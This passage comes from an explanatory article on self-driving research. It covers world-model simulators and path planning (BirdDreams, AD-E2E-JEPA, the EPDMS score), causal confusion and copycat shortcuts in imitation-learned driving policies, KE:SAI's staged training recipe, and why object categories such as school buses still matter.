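Seo and colleagues then gave both kinds of system manoeuvres that differed from the recordings and showed pairs of the resulting videos to 25 people. Of 375 judgments about which traffic behaved more realistically, 57% favoured BirdDreams, 24% favoured the other system and 19% were ties. Viewers also marked what was wrong with the video they had rejected:

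| Problem | BirdDreams, share of all comparisons | Other system, share of all comparisons | BirdDreams, share of its rejected videos | Other system, share of its rejected videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion | 9% | 27% | 38% | 47% |
| Unnatural driving | 6% | 24% | 25% | 42% |
| No reaction to other vehicles | 11% | 19% | 46% | 33% |

The last two columns show Seo and colleagues' figures divided by how often viewers rejected each system. Viewers who rejected a BirdDreams video most often complained that a reaction was missing. BirdDreams's advantage is therefore clearest for physically plausible motion and less clear for reactions, which matter most for a simulator.

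Viewers could also judge only whether the reaction was plausible, not whether it was correct, because nobody knows what the driver behind would have done if the car had cut in. Suppose that human drivers usually cut in when the car behind has already started to slow down. The network may then learn from the recordings that drivers always make room. A robotaxi that cuts in aggressively would look safer in such a simulator than on the road. Kori and Russo's conditions for answering what-if questions rule out this error only if the network's state includes whatever made the human driver decide to cut in.

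There is some evidence that the network uses the map as well as drawing it. Seo and colleagues adapted BirdDreams to predict the car's own path three seconds ahead. The typical error was 29.5 centimetres when the map input contained only noise and 27.4 centimetres when it contained the true map. The effect is small and the test covered only 100 clips, but it measured how changing the input affected the prediction, which a realism score does not do.

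### Choosing a path by predicting the view

A world model can also help to steer the car directly. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AD-E2E-JEPA*, tested this in September 2026 with a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which predicts representations instead of pixels. It works as follows:

1. DINOv3, a self-supervised image network that the researchers leave unchanged, encodes four front-camera frames covering the last two seconds.
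2. A small network compresses each frame's representation, cutting the number of image patches by a factor of 16 and the numbers per patch from 1,024 to 256.
3. A predictor takes the compressed frames and a movement of the car (forwards, sideways and turning), and predicts the representation half a second later. Repeating this eight times covers four seconds.
4. The system does this for each of 256 candidate paths and picks the one whose predicted final representation is closest to that of a goal image.

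The system picks the path i whose prediction ẑᵢ gives the smallest ‖z − ẑᵢ‖², where z is the representation of the goal image. No part of the system learns a driving policy.

Zhu and colleagues scored the chosen paths with EPDMS, a measure from the driving benchmark NAVSIM. For each scene it is

N · D · R · L · (5P + 5T + 2K + 2H + 2E) / 16

The four factors in front score the car on avoiding at-fault collisions (N), staying on the drivable area (D), driving in the right direction (R) and obeying traffic lights (L). The bracket combines progress (P), time to collision (T), lane keeping (K) and two measures of comfort (H and E). A path that is perfect except for P = 0.8 and E = 0 scores 13/16, or 81 out of 100. If the same path left the drivable area, D would be zero, making the whole score zero.

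The table gives averages over 12,146 scenes. LeWM is an earlier and simpler model of the same family.

| Model | Candidate paths | Seconds per scene | Final distance from goal | EPDMS | Without the four factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 256 | 0.7 | 14.6 m | 39.8 | 66.7 |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | 256 | 0.8 | 4.0 m | 67.3 | 84.1 |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | 1,024 | 2.5 | 3.2 m | 70.5 | 85.5 |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | 8,192 | 18.2 | 2.8 m | 72.9 | 86.5 |

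In this comparison, AD-E2E-JEPA trained on 70 hours of driving and LeWM on only 10, but that explains little of the gap in their scores, since AD-E2E-JEPA scored 64.9 after training on the same 10 hours. Two older models that keep the full representation took 92 and 101 seconds per scene, so the compression is an improvement, but the best-scoring version in the table still takes 18 seconds to produce a four-second plan. The version that takes 0.8 seconds chose a path that left the drivable area in about 18% of scenes, which is far too often for a real car.

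The goal image also makes the task easier than driving. It is the camera frame recorded four seconds later, so it shows where the human driver ended up. Finding the path that leads there mostly requires predicting how the view changes as the car moves. The network has clearly learned a good deal about this. When the researchers added the human driver's true path to the 256 candidates, the network ranked it first in 54% of scenes. The change in view is an effect of the car's actions, but buildings and lane markings are probably enough to predict it. The test doesn't show whether the network represents a pedestrian's intention or the weight of a bag, and the goal image already shows where the other road users went.

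Zhu and colleagues also reused the trained compressor in an ordinary policy that imitates human drivers. The policy scored 85.4, compared with 80.2 with an untrained compressor. Scores are harder to compare between papers because they depend on the version of the scoring code. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) reports 85.6 for its model with the original version and 89.1 with the updated one.

### Policies that copy the driver

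The most common way to train a driving policy end to end, from camera images to a path, is to have it imitate recordings of people driving. The recordings include the driver's actions but not the reasons for them.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recordings well, since a driver who is braking now is usually still braking a moment later. On the road it fails, because the light never comes on until the network brakes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

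Suppose a driver brakes five separate times in a recording of 1,000 frames. The driver's action changes only 10 times, so a policy that uses this shortcut and repeats the previous action is right in 99% of frames, even though it will never brake if it sets off without braking.

De Haan and colleagues used the dashboard only as an illustration, and ran their experiments on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same expert play, but also gave some of them the expert's previous action, shown in the games as a number in the corner of the screen. These networks needed far more examples to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better on recordings held back from training but played worse.

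They found the same pattern in results that Dequan Wang and colleagues had published for driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V:

| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely between runs, but the network that predicted recordings less accurately did better on every measure of actual driving.

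De Haan and colleagues propose finding out by experiment which inputs matter. They train one network that works with any subset of its inputs, then let it play with different subsets and keep the one that earns the most reward. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, so the method estimates the value of each input separately instead of trying every subset. In Pong, the method kept the information about the ball and paddles and discarded the number. This is unusually direct evidence that a policy depends on the right causes, but it comes from a simple game, and trying out bad policies on a public road would be dangerous.

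The problem persists in 2026. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form has so far needed its own fix or an expensive procedure in which an expert corrects the policy as it acts. In one form, the *copycat problem*, the policy repeats past actions. In another, a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an open training recipe published in November, deals with two such shortcuts. One is the car's own speed, since continuing at the same speed is usually what the human driver did. The other is a set of target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the route, which a policy may steer towards even when one lies off the road. The recipe withholds both inputs at first:

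- In the first stage, the network learns perception only, from labelled maps and boxes.
- In the second, it learns to plan a path and receives the car's speed, but no target points.
- In the third, it receives target points, but training drops each of the three with a probability of 91%. Since 0.91³ ≈ 0.75, three quarters of the examples have none.

The planner also learns to choose one of several possible paths. At a fork where some drivers went left and others right, a network trained to minimise its average error might steer between the two roads.

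KE:SAI found that adding the target points late worked better than providing them from the start, with the same amount of compute. The policy trains in under a day on eight GPUs with about 1,800 hours of public driving data. In one simulator it beat Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, which had trained on 80,000 hours, and it did about as well as the best comparable policies on six benchmarks. These results make it less likely that the policy depends on the quirks of one benchmark, but they wouldn't reveal a shortcut that works on all six. A more direct test would change the speed input but not the video and check whether the policy still brakes for the car ahead.

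Policies also have to handle their own mistakes, which lead them into situations that rarely appear in recordings of good human drivers. *LaWanle* (2026) trains a policy partly on situations that the policy got into. Without these examples, its turn completion rate is 9 to 15 percentage points lower. Even with them, it fails a quarter of the turns on one benchmark and about half on two others.

*TerraTransfer++* (2026) uses no recordings of human driving. A policy first learns by driving among copies of itself in a simplified simulator, then a second network learns to recover the same information from camera images. On a set of realistic simulated scenes, the camera version outperformed every published end-to-end method based on imitation. The policy would have gained little by copying its own last action, because braking late has consequences in the simulator. But the policy can learn only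 the causes that the simulator includes.

### Why cars still need categories

A stopped school bus and a stopped tour bus can fill the same voxels and weigh the same, but the law requires drivers to stop only for the school bus. Legislators made that distinction, and it can't be inferred from the buses' physical properties. A network trained on lidar might learn that traffic often stops near certain buses, but it would be learning how drivers behave, including those who illegally drive past, rather than what the law requires.

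Categories also help predict behaviour. A child and a rubbish bin may both appear as a stationary column of voxels about a metre high, but the child could be in the road a second later. A careful driver therefore slows down near the child before there is any movement to measure. A system that waited for the voxels to move would have less time to brake.

Several of the designs above depend on labels. BirdDreams learned from maps that colour pedestrians, crosswalks and vehicles differently, and KE:SAI's method begins with labelled scenes. A rule attached to a label is also easier to inspect and correct than behaviour encoded in millions of parameters. Waymo, for example, could program its cars to stay still for a school bus with its stop arm out, without having to train a network on examples.

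A system can use labels without repeating Uber's mistake of discarding an object's history when its label changes. It can also use the probability of each label to decide how careful to be. Given the harms in the bag example, a 20% chance that a stopped vehicle is a school bus with its lights flashing is ample reason to stop, even though "school bus" isn't the most likely label.

Engineers can also choose labels that carry more information about hidden causes. A label such as "would damage the car" could lead a network to represent hardness, just as "needs two people to lift" led one to represent mass in the conveyor-belt example. Such labels would have to come from physical tests or collision records instead of photographs.
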